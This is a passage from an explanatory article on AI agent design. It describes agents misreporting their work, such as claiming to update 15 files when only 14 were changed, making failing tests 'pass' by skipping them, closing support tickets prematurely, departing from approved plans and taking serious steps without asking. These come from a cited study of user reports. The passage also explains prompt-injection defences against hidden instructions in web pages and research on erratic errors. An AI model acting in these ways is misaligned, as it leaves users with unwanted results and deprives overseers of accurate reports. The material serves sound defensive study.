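| Unrestricted agent | The model reads results and picks any tool | Any action its tools allow |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes the steps before reading | The details within those steps |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only, say, yes or no | The answer for that document |
| Dual model | One model reads but has no tools, and another uses tools but never sees the text | A value that the first model extracts |
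| Action selector | The model picks from a set list and never sees the results | Nothing, if the text is only in the results |

The map-reduce design relies on splitting. If an assistant has to find this month's invoices, a separate model looks at each file and reports whether it is one of them. A hostile file can cause the model reading it to report it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the system treats the other files.

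Fixing the plan in advance makes an agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues openly accept this limitation, since their designs deliberately prevent agents from doing arbitrary tasks. An agent with a fixed plan to search for flights to Oslo's main airport can't try Torp if the fares are too high. The plan could include Torp as a branch, but only if the planner identified that option at the start. The harness could also let the model write a new plan, but if the model has already read the hotel's page, the hidden instruction can influence the new plan and defeat the protection. Most of the replanning that makes agents useful depends on reading results, so a designer has to choose for each task whether flexibility or protection matters more. For the Oslo trip, a reasonable compromise is to let the agent search freely with tools that can't spend money or send anything, then book from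 a fixed plan that the traveller has approved.

### Erratic and systematic errors

Agents that fail equally often can fail in different ways. Suppose a trip costs €480. One agent always reports €500, and another reports €460 half the time and €500 the other half. Both are €20 out every time, but the first makes a systematic error and the second an erratic one. Statisticians separate the two with the formula

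average squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between an agent's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter. The first agent has a squared bias of 400 and no variance, and the second has no bias and a variance of 400.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures "error-incoherence", the share of a model's total error that comes from variance between its answers. The researchers sampled at least 30 answers per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The share of error from variance grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. The researchers expect the failures of very capable AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

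Question difficulty can't fully explain the pattern, even though models reason longer on harder questions. Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question and found that the longer ones were more erratic, though about equally accurate. But a model may also reason longer because it is already struggling, in which case the length is a symptom. Consistent with this, giving models a larger reasoning budget made their errors somewhat less erratic.

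The measure is also a share of total error, so it can rise even as behaviour becomes steadier. If a better model cuts the squared bias from 300 to 50 and the variance from 100 to 50, its answers scatter less than before, yet the erratic share rises from 25% to 50%. The results on model size were also mixed. Larger models' errors were less erratic on easy questions, while on the hardest ones the trend went the other way but was noisy.

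The forecast about accidents extrapolates beyond these data. The main tests have known right answers, and a model that picks wrong answers inconsistently on a science exam could still pursue a goal consistently elsewhere. A small share of systematic error may also matter more than a large share of erratic error, because combining repeated samples can cancel out only the erratic errors. Combining several answers reduced the erratic share in these experiments, as expected, and the same effect explains why voting on single moves worked so well in the Towers of Hanoi.

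If long runs are more erratic, splitting a task into short subtasks and checking the result of each should make the outcome vary less. But a wrong assumption in the plan or the briefing is a systematic error, and every subagent that receives it will repeat it.

### Following what happened

Splitting a task also leaves more to inspect, because the run produces a plan, briefings, tool calls and results instead of only an answer. A person can check the hotel search without reading the flight search, and if the total is wrong, they can look for the step where it went wrong. But the record they have to search is long, and steps that each look acceptable can add up to an unacceptable result.

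Some parts of the record are also more reliable than others. The harness logs the tool calls, so the log shows what the agent did. The model writes the plans, explanations and reports, which may not match the log. Comparing them with the log can expose a false report of an action, but it can't show whether a stated reason was the real one. The model may also make decisions that it doesn't explain. Paglieri and colleagues' training experiment suggested that a model can learn to plan without writing its plans down.

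Users often report such mismatches. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for what they call delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way the user didn't expect or want. They excluded cases where the agent couldn't do the work. A language model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted them into seven groups.

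| Group | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources | 29.0% | Keeps running without making progress |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports an action it never took |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Takes a serious step without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounds more certain than it should |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals customers' names |
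| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Makes failing tests "pass" by skipping them |

Departures from an expected or approved plan made up 11.5% of all the failures, and false reports of actions 10.3%. In one case, an agent reported updating 15 files when it had updated only 14. A visible plan therefore helps people check an agent but doesn't guarantee what it will do.

In many of these cases the agent could have finished the task and still let the user down. One agent rewrote a document when the user wanted advice on it. Another, judged on how fast it closed support tickets, closed them before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. Either agent could have passed a test of the end result.

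The percentages show what people post about on Reddit, mostly in communities interested in coding, not how often agents fail. Mittal and colleagues checked this by showing descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users. How often these users had experienced each kind of failure was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. Flattery and excessive apology, for example, made up 1.3% of the Reddit failures, but 13 of the 16 people asked about them had experienced them. Only about half of the participants could recall a specific failure before they saw the descriptions.

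The users also rated the most serious kinds of failure as the hardest to notice. Only 14 to 17 users rated each kind, but the pattern is plausible because users can see flattery in the reply, while a disabled security check may appear only in the log. Asking users whether an agent behaved well will therefore miss some of the worst cases.

ShellBench checks for violations without relying on users to notice them. Of the attempts that met every requirement for correct work, 11.2% broke at least one safety requirement, such as keeping private information out of an email. The researchers didn't measure how much harm these violations would have caused, and an attempt could violate a safety requirement by leaving something out as well as by doing something forbidden.
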